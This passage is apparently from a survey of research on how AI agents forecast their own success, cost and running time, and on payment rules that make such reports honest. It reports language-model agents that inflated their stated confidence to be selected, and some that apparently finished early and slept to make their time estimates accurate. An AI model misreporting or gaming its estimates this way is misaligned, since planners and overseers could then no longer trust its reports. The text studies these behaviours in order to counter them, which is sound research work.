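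In the second experiment, a model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one Python problem. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program or lost $1 for an incorrect one. Before each decision, it stated its chance of success and could see its earlier contracts and results. Barkan and colleagues drew the problems from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They built 512 sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable problems. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it would complete correctly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

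Every model's average forecast was still above 0.5 on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth, and earned more as a result. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also increased their profits considerably, mostly by accepting fewer contracts, since their discrimination barely changed.

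The models made poor decisions because their forecasts were too high, not because they ignored them. For example, if component N earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, a job is worth taking when its chance of success is above 0.5. Based on its own forecasts, N would accept all 100 jobs for a predicted gain of $60, but it would actually lose $20. With the corrected forecasts, it would take only the first 50 jobs and earn $20.

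To test whether the models' decisions followed from their forecasts, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much profit the model had made so far. In each group they looked for a threshold such that the model accepted contracts with forecasts above it and declined the rest. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. At the threshold p, a rational component is indifferent between accepting and declining:

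p × u(profit + 1) + (1 − p) × u(profit − 1) = u(profit)

where u is the value the component places on a given profit. For example, a threshold of 0.6 at zero profit means that losing a dollar matters 1.5 times as much as gaining one. The values that Barkan and colleagues calculated rose with profit for every model, as they should for a rational decision-maker, and all the models were averse to risk. This explains why a small drop in confidence led some models to decline many more contracts.

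The models wrote each forecast and decision in a single line, which may have made them look more consistent. Still, the result suggests that a planner should ask components for forecasts, correct them and make the decision itself, instead of letting components choose jobs based on their own forecasts.

### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment tested whether models forecast better once they have started a task. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task. Each model gave a new forecast after every call and a final one after submitting its repair. The researchers told each model in the prompt that they were testing its forecasts, not its repairs.

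The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all four from OpenAI, had significantly better discrimination after the work than at the first step. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

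*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder repair tasks. One copy of a model did the repair, and a second copy estimated the first's chance of success. When estimating before the repair, the second copy could read the code but not run it. When estimating afterwards, it saw the proposed repair. In a further version, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table gives the average forecasts, with AUROC in brackets.

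| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini forecast a 77 percent success rate after seeing repairs that worked 22 percent of the time, the largest gap in the "after" column, and its forecasts before the work were even further off. A planner that gave each job to the model with the highest forecast would nearly always choose Gemini, which succeeded least often. Correcting each model's forecasts for its track record would reverse that choice. But Gemini's forecasts before the work were so close to 100 percent that, even corrected, they would give the planner almost no information about which jobs Gemini could do.

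All three models were slightly worse at distinguishing successes from failures after the work than before it. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but one case suggests a reason for them. Before a change to a web browser's dark mode, the forecaster gave a 45 percent chance of success because the repair depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82 percent after seeing a plausible repair, but the repair failed.

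On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about the other's repairs as well as their own, so favouritism towards its own work does not explain a model's overconfidence. Both rated GPT's repairs higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude's average fell from 58 percent to 37 and then 17, which is below its true success rate. GPT's fell from 67 percent to 47. Confidence fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the apparent improvement in calibration did little to distinguish them. Only Gemini's discrimination between the two improved, from 0.49 to 0.64. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long tasks, stated confidence became more informative only near the end. A planner therefore can't rely on a component's stated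 confidence to identify a failing job early enough to stop it.

### Asking the component to look for bugs

Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts of all three models by 12 to 15 points. In one task, a program had to start returning an extra piece of information about each book, and the attempted repair was wrong. An ordinary reviewer saw a tidy one-line change and gave it an 85 percent chance of being right. A reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would leave out the new information, and gave the change a 25 percent chance.

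The benefit differed by model. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones, so searching for bugs lowered its forecasts without better separating successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated GPT much better by rescaling its ordinary forecasts to fit the outcomes, which reduced the average gap between forecast and success rate to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT looked for bugs. Low calibration error means little on its own, since a planner could reach zero by replacing every forecast with GPT's overall success rate. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Both models' forecasts therefore separated successes from failures better, which rescaling could not have achieved, though neither result is statistically significant.

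The search for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. When they looked for bugs afterwards, they agreed on 44 percent of tasks and were right on 38 percent of those. Agreement between components was thus weak evidence, a known problem in the theory of peer prediction when components share the same mistakes.

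### Newer models and training

*Blind Spots* (2026) found that newer models were still overconfident on command-line tasks. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. A planner that compared their raw forecasts would therefore favour the small model more than it should, and subtracting the same number of points from each forecast would not correct both.

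A planner that trains its own components can apply a proper scoring rule during training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this in simulated household tasks, scoring the agent's confidence at each step against the final result. This cut the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it worse at the tasks. The agent also became better at predicting, in the early steps, which attempts would succeed. From the first step, it could recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

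Knowing which jobs are hard helps a planner decide which to attempt, but it helps less in choosing between components if the same jobs are hard for all of them. That choice requires comparing several components' chances of success on the same job, which none of these AUROC figures measures.

### Forecasts of token use

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested how well eight models could predict the number of tokens they would use on 500 software repair tasks. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each could inspect the code and run existing tests before making an estimate. The researchers collected three forecasts per task and compared them with the tokens used in four runs.

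The best correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. For input tokens, the best was 0.38, from Kimi K2. Even with the best linear correction, forecasts with a correlation of 0.39 would account for only about 15 percent of the variation in use between tasks. Every model also underestimated its use, especially of input tokens.

Input token use is hard to predict because the agent rereads the whole conversation in every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, 20 rounds use 420,000 input tokens, but 40 rounds use 1.64 million. An agent that expects half as many rounds as it needs will underestimate its input by nearly three quarters. Chance also limits how accurate any forecast can be. When the same model repeated the same task four times, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

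The forecasts could be expensive too. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6 percent as much as the task and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32 percent as much, while forecasts from Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. The more expensive forecasts were not the best ones. A planner that asked several such components for quotes could easily spend more on the quotes than on the job.

The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the answers. Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the example on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Underestimation got worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

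More recent models show the same bias. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B on a puzzle, web-style research questions, software repair and warehouse management. At every step, the model either estimated a range for the resources it still needed or declared the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

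Their warnings were still useful when they came. Stopping a run whenever the model labeled the task impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Forecasts of running time

Agents tend to err in the opposite direction when they forecast time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent models how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the models in separate runs without a limit.

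| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | about 3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 times |

For a time forecast, the counterpart of discrimination is how much the forecast rises when the job takes longer. All three models did well on this measure. When the actual time doubled, Sol's and Fable's forecasts rose by about 85 percent on average, and Astra's slightly more than doubled. A planner could therefore make Sol's forecasts much more accurate by dividing them by three, though some would still be too high and others too low.

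In a preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were asked how long it would take to rebuild various programs. Both tended to answer around an hour and a half, whatever the program, and dividing their forecasts by a fixed number cannot fix that. Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Opus's average forecast was close only because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess. When a program took ten times longer, Opus's forecast was only about 1.7 times higher. The three newer models may have done better partly because their 222 tasks were more varied, which makes long jobs easier to tell from short ones.

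In another preliminary test, replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question changed the estimates by about 10 percent. A planner therefore cannot assume that cost claims are always too low, and has to measure the bias separately for each model, unit of cost and form of question.

An accurate time estimate may also hide wasted time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5 percent of that time in 63 percent of runs. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose records they could classify, the agent appeared to finish early and then slept. A component that can do this could make its own time estimate accurate by waiting.

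### Forecasting from outside

A planner can also forecast a component's results without asking it. The simplest forecast is the component's past average, which can help a lot in finding the cheapest component. In Bai and colleagues' study, Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on average. The models ranked in nearly the same order by token use on the 230 tasks they all solved and the 100 they all failed. Experts' ratings of task difficulty were less helpful, since 11 percent of the tasks they expected to take a person over an hour used fewer tokens than the average 15-minute task.

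*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trained predictors of agents' success on their internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. In all nine combinations of model and task, such a predictor had both the best discrimination and the best overall accuracy, ahead of predictors that used only the probabilities of the agent's output. This shows that agents can contain usable information about their chances of success that their outputs don't reveal. But a planner can read activations only in models it runs itself, so the method doesn't help with an outside vendor's component.

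Outside predictors can also score well by learning which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes comparing them with a baseline that uses the results of earlier attempts at the same task but no information from the current one. Only a predictor that beats this baseline shows that watching the attempt improves prediction.

Watching the work does help with cost. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, recorded 11,712 runs by six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the runs from some of the tasks to train a forecaster. It never asks the agent for an estimate. It divides a run into segments and predicts three things about each: the number of calls to the model, how much text the segment adds to the conversation, and the remaining token use. It then adds up the segments, including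 the cost of rereading:

cost of rereading = text added by the earlier segment × number of calls in the later segment

If one segment adds 4,000 tokens and the next has five calls, those calls read an extra 20,000 tokens in total. The forecaster updates its estimate after each call, and the updates together take about 33 milliseconds of computing time per software repair.

The table shows the average error in tokens for GPT-5.4 on software repair:

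| Time of forecast | TokenCast | GPT-5.4's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 144,000 | 152,000 |
| During the work | 80,000 | 126,000 |

Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with the best of four other methods in each combination of model and task. Its error was on average 2.2 percent higher when it forecast cost before the work began, but 27.8 percent lower when it forecast the remaining cost after completed calls. So an outside forecaster like this helps a planner much more in deciding whether to continue a job than in choosing who should start it. In a replay of 288 recorded runs, using its forecasts to decide when to stop took 21.3 percent fewer tokens than using a fixed budget. The same number of runs reached their recorded end, but the replay did not check whether the repairs worked.

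TokenCast also estimated the uncertainty in its forecasts better than the agents did. Before the work began, both gave ranges meant to contain the true cost 90 percent of the time. TokenCast's ranges contained it 82 percent of the time, and the agents' ranges 53 percent. The agents' ranges were less than half as wide as TokenCast's, so the agents were overconfident about cost as well as success.

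The forecaster depends on a record of similar jobs. On a type of task absent from its training data, its error during the work was 1.47 times that of the agent's own forecast. After 20 tasks of the new type, the ratio fell to 0.85. A planner facing an unfamiliar kind of work may therefore have to start with the component's own estimates and collect results until it can replace them.

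## Experiments on whether AI agents misreport when selection depends on the report

Zhou and colleagues tested agents that could gain from reporting a false number, unlike the models in the forecasting experiments. In their main experiment, six language-model agents, two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed over 200 web searches. For each search, every agent proposed documents and stated the probability that its proposal was relevant. A coordinator used the documents from the two agents that stated the highest probabilities, and each of those agents earned 1 point.

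### How close to the cutoff a lie pays

Suppose an agent believes its chance is q, which would leave it just outside the top two, and a report of q + d would get it in. Its payoff is the benefit of selection, b, plus a Brier score multiplied by some weight. Exaggerating by d lowers the expected Brier score by d², so the lie changes the agent's expected payoff by:

b − weight × d²

Inflating therefore pays whenever the selection benefit exceeds the weight times d squared. Put the other way round, an agent gains by lying if it is within √(b ÷ weight) of the cutoff. With a benefit of 1, that range shrinks slowly as the planner raises the weight:

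| Weight on the Brier score | Distance from the cutoff within which a lie pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the whole scale) |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 |

No finite weight reduces the range to zero, because the agent gets the whole benefit as soon as it crosses the cutoff, while the penalty for a very small exaggeration is near zero. A single lie near the cutoff does little harm, since the honest agent it displaces was at most d better. The harm grows when several agents exaggerate at once and the ranking no longer reflects what they believe.

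Zhou and colleagues set both the benefit and the weight to 1. Any exaggeration that got an agent selected therefore left the agent better off, and the Brier score only discouraged it from exaggerating more than it needed to.

### What the models reported

The researchers fixed each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence under three sets of payoffs. The model had no tool for working out which report would earn the highest payoff.

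| Payoffs described to the model | Average rise in stated confidence | Agents below the cutoff that claimed enough to get in |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | 0% |
| Selection only | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection and a Brier score | 0.070 | 51.6% |

Nearly all the AI components in this experiment overclaimed when they stood to gain, a rate that the theory of unchecked claims does not specify. If half of all components could do a job, as in the earlier example, overclaiming at this rate would make a claim of ability correct only 51 percent of the time.

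The Brier score reduced exaggeration by two thirds, although agents could still gain by exaggerating. About half the agents that could have benefited from lying to get selected didn't do so. They may have been reluctant to lie or not realized that lying would benefit them.

The payoffs existed only as text in the prompt. A deployed component isn't usually told that selection is worth a point, so the 95.8 percent figure measures how these models respond to a stated incentive and may be a poor guide to how often components overclaim in ordinary use.

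### Audited pivot scoring, term by term

Zhou and colleagues compared two remedies. The simpler one is Boutilier's compensation rule, which subtracts the selection benefit and pays a proper score. The other, their own, is audited pivot scoring, which adds two terms taken from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule. The planner audits each agent with a fixed probability, including the agents it didn't select, and sets that probability before it sees any reports. Each agent then receives:

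transfer = − benefit − pivot charge + (place value × outcome + weight × Brier score) ÷ audit probability

The planner pays the part in brackets only to agents it audits. The division keeps the average payment the same, as it did when the planner chose plans at random.

The first term takes back what the agent gained by being selected. The pivot charge is the value that the other agents lose because this one takes part. To calculate it, the planner uses the other agents' reports to find the highest total they could have offered without this agent, then subtracts the total they offer in the actual selection. An agent that isn't selected displaces nobody, so it pays nothing.

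The place value is 1 for the first place and about 0.63 for the second. The outcome is 1 if the agent's documents prove relevant and 0 if they don't, so a selected agent earns its place value only when its documents are relevant. Together with the pivot charge, this ties the agent's expected payoff to the total value of the selection, so honest reporting benefits the agent for the same reason as in the rules for cost claims.

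Under these terms alone, the agent would be free to give any report that leads to the same selection. In one case Zhou and colleagues work through, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without affecting its payoff. The Brier score removes this freedom because only reporting the true belief maximises it.

For example, suppose an agent believes 0.5 and its two best rivals report 0.9 and 0.6. If it claimed 0.61, it would take second place from the rival at 0.6. Under audited pivot scoring, it would then expect a credit of 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.315 and a charge of 0.63 × 0.6 = 0.378, and it would also lose 0.012 on the Brier score.

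| Rule | Change in expected payoff from claiming 0.61 |
|---|---|
| Selection only | +1 |
| Selection and Brier score | +0.988 |
| Compensated Brier score | −0.012 |
| Audited pivot scoring | −0.075 |

Both remedies make the lie unprofitable, but the compensated Brier score does so by a very small margin. An agent that slightly misjudged its payoffs could easily tell the lie anyway.

### Agents that could see their payoffs

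In a second experiment, the models could call a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. The tool didn't mark the best one, and the models still chose what to submit. They also saw their rivals' reports.

| Rule | Reports that crossed the cutoff | Searches where the selection matched honest reports | Choices with the highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and Brier score | 75.3% | 0% | 78.3% |
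| Compensated Brier score | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Under the plain Brier score, 75.3 percent of agents that could cross the cutoff did so, compared with 51.6 percent in the earlier experiment, where agents had no tool. The experiments differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that some agents in the earlier one held back because they didn't know exaggerating would help them. A planner that relies on components not noticing when a lie would help them may therefore be misled by components that are more capable or have better tools.

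Crossings almost disappeared under both compensated rules. Under the simpler rule, the models picked the highest payoff more often, and the selection matched the honest one more often. Audited pivot scoring led to fewer crossings and slightly more accurate reports.

The task was fairly easy, however, because the agent's initial confidence was always among the permitted reports and, under the compensated rules, had the highest payoff in the list. The models therefore showed that they could read a list of payoffs and usually act on it. The experiment without the tool did not include either compensated rule, so nobody yet knows whether describing these formulas would be enough to keep a model honest.

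### What an optimiser did in their place

Many of the paper's most impressive figures come from replays in which a program chose the final reports instead of a language model. Zhou and colleagues kept the models' documents and beliefs, and the program calculated which report would give each agent the highest reward. Under the plain Brier score, the program's reports differed from the beliefs by 0.354 on average and never led to the honest selection. Under audited pivot scoring, they differed by 0.001 on average and led to the honest selection 99.2 percent of the time.

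A second replay used 50 faults in a database, with six specialist agents competing for two places. Replacing the plain Brier score with audited pivot scoring raised the success rate for the top two diagnoses from 62.7 to 90.7 percent. These results confirm the algebra and show how much distorted selection can reduce performance. They are not evidence that language models report honestly, since a program that maximises its payoff will report honestly under any rule that gives honest reports the highest payoff.

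DeepSeek had the most accurate beliefs of the three models, but in the replay its reports under the plain Brier score were off by 0.668, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. The optimiser chose all of these reports. Zhou and colleagues point out that the size of the distortion depends on how far a belief lies from the cutoff, and they warn against concluding that one family of models is more strategic.

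The replays do help compare the two remedies. When the researchers added small random errors to the program's payoff estimates, the program changed the selection in 18.6 percent of cases under the compensated Brier score and 11.2 percent under audited pivot scoring. Giving the Brier score about eight times the weight closed the gap, but it also made the variance that audits add to that part of the payment 64 times as large.

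When the agents discussed their confidence before reporting, the average squared error of their beliefs fell from 0.414 to 0.198. Yet selecting agents by the revised beliefs lowered a standard measure of search ranking quality from 0.453 to 0.364. The beliefs had become more accurate overall but less useful for choosing between agents. No payment rule for honest reports can fix this, because the problem is in the agents' beliefs rather than their incentives.

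### Few audits and a wrong estimate of the benefit

Auditing one agent in ten instead of every agent multiplied the variance of the payments by 15.4 in the search task and 30.1 in the database task. The planner audited no agents in more than half the rounds.

Suppose the agent at 0.6 in the example reports honestly, takes second place and faces a 10 percent chance of an audit. In the nine rounds out of ten without an audit, it returns the benefit, pays a charge of 0.315 and gets nothing back. In the audited round, it gains about 14 points if its documents are relevant and about 6 if they aren't. A component with no money in reserve can't take part, just as it can't under payment by results.

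The planner must also know how much each agent benefits from being selected. When the planner's figure for this benefit was exactly right, audited pivot scoring and the compensated Brier score both led to the honest selection 100 percent of the time. In a replay where the true benefit differed from the planner's figure by 5 percent, audited pivot scoring did so only 46.5 percent of the time, and the compensated Brier score about 15 percent.

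The threshold result explains why such a small error matters. If the planner underestimates the benefit by 0.05, any agent within √0.05, or about 0.22, of the cutoff can gain by lying under the compensated Brier score. Audited pivot scoring narrows this range to about 0.07 for an agent aiming for second place, because the agent also loses 0.63 × d by displacing a better rival, where d is its distance from the cutoff.

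A planner will rarely know to within 5 percent what exposure or future work is worth to an outside vendor. Zhou and colleagues exclude such benefits from their guarantee, along with collusion and agents that shape the work itself to win selection.

### Language models in truthful auctions

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule does not require estimating a component's belief, but it assumes that a bidder will recognise honesty as its best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested this assumption in a sealed-bid auction for one item, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Three agents had private values of 40, 65 and 90.

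The winner bid 90 in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid 90 once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right agent won all 60 auctions. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that an auction rule's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically carry over to language models and depends on which model is bidding.

However, the smaller model lost no money by deviating from honest bids. If the closest rival bids 65, a winner earns 25 whether it bids 75, 90 or 100. An honest bid never earns less than another bid, but in this auction many other bids earned just as much. A more demanding test would vary the rivals' bids so that an inaccurate bid sometimes lost money. The study also used only two models, and the researchers had to rerun one of them because their program had read the wrong number from its answers.

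Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, had 25 commercial models bid in an auction on behalf of a client, with instructions to maximise the client's expected surplus. The rival's bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. When the winner pays its own bid, the best bid is half the client's value. Seventeen models bid half the reported value at all 25 values Dube tried, up to the 300 ceiling. Dube also tested five models in an auction where the winner pays the rival's bid. All five bid the full reported value, as theory says a bidder should under that rule.

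But the client could still gain by lying to its own bidding agent. Dube passed every bid through a cap that left the first 40 units unchanged and kept 40 percent of anything above that. A client with a value of 200 wants a bid of 100. If it reports 200, the model bids 100 and the cap reduces this to 64. If it reports 380, the model bids 190 and the cap reduces this to the 100 the client wants.

The cap had the same effect in the auction where honest bidding would otherwise have been best. Across the five models, clients did best by inflating their values by a factor of 1.54 on average. A planner that trims or discounts bids before running a truthful auction may therefore create an incentive to misreport, which the auction was meant to remove.

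### Honest rankings without payments

Some planners could ask components to rank the jobs they want and then match components to jobs. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested three standard matching methods on language-model agents in simulated labour markets, school admissions and nursery allocation. In the first, deferred acceptance, applicants propose to options in order of preference, and each option provisionally keeps its best applicant so far. The second is a variant of deferred acceptance that gives applicants better matches but sometimes rewards misreporting. In the third, top trading cycles, participants trade places in a circle until nobody can gain from a further trade.

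The agents ranked their options honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments with the first two methods. But top trading cycles, under which no participant can gain by lying, did not always produce more honesty than the variant under which lying can help. It probably would have if incentives were the main reason for the agents' honesty. Perhaps the models were mostly following the prompt's instruction to state their preferences.

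That would also fit the exaggeration Zhou and colleagues observed. In their contest, a higher number obviously improved an agent's chances, whereas finding a profitable lie in a matching method takes several steps of reasoning. This kind of honesty is somewhat reassuring for a planner, but the honesty could disappear if a component became better at finding profitable lies or had a tool that found them.

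### Rewards that change the model

All these experiments set the payoffs in the prompt or the scoring and left the models unchanged. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead used rewards to train two models together, a solver and an auditor. The solver answers a problem or declines it. The auditor decides whether to challenge the answer and earns a reward for catching a bad one.

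In their basic model the solver gains something from giving a persuasive bad answer. The two models are in equilibrium when neither gains by changing its behaviour:

rate of audits = gain from a bad answer ÷ (reward for a good answer − reward for a bad answer that the auditor catches)

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

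The first formula is the usual ratio of the gain from lying to the penalty. The second doesn't include the solver's penalty. Suppose the gain from a bad answer is 1 and the gap between the solver's two rewards is 5. The auditor gets 10 for a catch, loses 2 for each audit and loses another 2 for a false alarm. The auditor checks 20 percent of answers, and 67 percent of answers are good. Doubling the solver's reward gap cuts the audit rate to 10 percent but leaves the share of good answers at 67 percent, because the auditor checks less when it expects to catch less. Increasing the reward for a catch to 40 would raise the share of good answers to 90 percent.

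This result depends on an auditor that responds to its own rewards. A planner avoids the problem if it commits to a fixed audit rate, but may not if it delegates its audits to another component.

Training doesn't naturally settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues had a controller adjust the rewards during training. With Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, this reduced confident wrong solutions by up to 52 percent compared with their best alternatives. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, the reduction was 32 percent compared with a fixed reward for right and wrong answers. A solver trained without an auditor ended up declining almost everything.

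Declining a problem is a simple capability claim. The experiment suggests that training can make such claims more accurate without making the model refuse all work. However, it tested one small model on a type of problem where correctness is fairly easy to check, and the solver did not compete with other components for the work.

### Prompts that change what a component wants

Guo (2026) raises a more basic objection to payment rules in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong. These rules assume that each participant has one fixed set of preferences. A language model may prefer plan 1 to plan 2 under one prompt and the reverse under another, so it may have no true valuation to report. Guo presents a theorem that, for such agents, there is always some choice of prompts for which honesty is not a dominant strategy under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule.

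The proof contains a sign error. Suppose that under its current prompt an agent values plan 1 at 10 and plan 2 at 8, while the other agents together value them at 9 and 4. An honest report leads to plan 1. If the agent instead reports the preferences it would have had under the other prompt, the result is plan 2, which is worth 2 less to the agent and 5 less to the others. The actual rule charges an agent for the harm it does to others, so the agent would pay 5 more and be 7 worse off overall. Guo's formula has the opposite sign, so the agent pays 5 less and appears to gain 3 by lying. With the correct sign, an agent whose prompt stays fixed can't gain this way.

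Guo's own measurements also suggest that the effect was small. In 500 simple strategic games, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B reversed their preferences between prompts at estimated rates of 1.5 to 3.1 percent. In 11 to 19 percent of cases, they chose a worse move than they could have found by looking two steps ahead. For these models, which are now old, ordinary mistakes were a much bigger problem than changing preferences.

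Guo recommends rules under which honesty is obviously best, because at each step its worst result is at least as good as the best result of deviating. One example is a series of offers to do a job at a stated price, each of which a component can accept or refuse. The recommendation seems sensible for models that make mistakes, whether or not the theorem holds.

The objection still identifies a real assumption. One reply is that economists can treat a participant as if it had preferences when its choices are consistent enough, without knowing what it really wants. Most of the models in Dube's study meet this standard under a fixed prompt. Dube asked five of them the same questions five times each, and the answers never varied. Agarwal and colleagues assume even less, since they call a behaviour incentivised if the training signal makes it more likely, without supposing that the model thinks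 about rewards.

Probability reports look less stable. When Zhou and colleagues asked their agents to report again with nothing at stake, the answers differed from the agents' initial confidence by 0.185 on average. A scoring rule that rewards an agent for stating its belief is much less effective if the belief changes that much each time the planner asks.

The reply also applies only to prompts under which someone has observed the model. The bidding agents in Dube's study sought a surplus for the client because their instructions told them to, and other instructions could have produced other bids. When an outside vendor runs a component, the planner can treat the vendor as the participant. The vendor wants revenue whatever prompt it writes, and choosing the prompt is part of how it bids. If payments reach the vendor, a truthful rule gives it a reason to write prompts that lead to honest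 claims.

This doesn't help when someone with no stake in the payments can alter the prompt, for instance by hiding instructions in a document the component reads before it bids. It also gives the planner no assurance after a model update. Dube proposes estimating from samples how much a client could gain by misreporting to its agent, and repeating the test once the agent's behaviour may have changed by more than a set amount. A planner could test its own models this way, but for an outside component it would need the vendor to disclose each update.

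## Token bills and tool directories in deployed services

Deployed services already rely on self-reports in two places. Companies that run language models count the tokens they bill for, and providers of tools and agents write the descriptions that a planner uses to choose among them. Payment rules rarely give either group an incentive to report truthfully.

### Why a provider gains by overcounting

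Most providers charge a fixed price per token. The user sees the text and a token count, but only the provider sees which tokens the model produced. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In their example, a model generates the answer "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens instead, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the user would see the same word.

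Suppose the provider charges 10 per token and spends 6 on each token the model generates. Each token it reports beyond those generated adds 10 to its profit, because its revenue depends on the tokens it reports and its cost on the tokens it generates. The last two columns show what happens if it charges 2.5 per character instead.

| Tokens generated | Tokens reported | Cost | Bill per token | Profit | Bill per character | Profit |
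|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 40 | 28 | 20 | 8 |

"Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it into tokens, so under per-character pricing the false report earns the provider nothing extra. Velasco and colleagues prove that when the bill is a sum of token prices, only per-character pricing removes the incentive to misreport. Every way of splitting a text must cost the same, or a provider that generated a cheaper split would report a more expensive one. Since one possible split is into single characters, the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters.

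However, charging per character makes the provider's profit vary. If the model really had generated "Damascus" as four tokens, the provider would have spent 24 and received 20. It can keep its average margin by setting the price per character to the old price per token times the average number of tokens per character. In a test with a small Llama model and a margin of 20 percent, 92.4 percent of answers remained profitable after the switch. The answers that lost money had unusually few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do.

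Competition can make the problem worse. A rival could advertise a price of 5 per token but report four tokens for "Damascus", and so also charge 20. A planner that compared price lists would choose the rival and save nothing. The advertised price is in effect a cost claim in a unit the seller can redefine.

Per-character pricing only stops a provider from misreporting how it split the text into tokens. The provider still earns more if its model writes longer answers, and it can run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Per-character pricing also works only if the user can count the characters in the text.

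### Reasoning that the user pays for but cannot see

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. Providers often bill for this reasoning but show the user only a summary, partly because competitors could use the full text to train similar models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured four OpenAI models of the time and found between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token. At the low end of that range, about 96 percent of the output users pay for is hidden from them.

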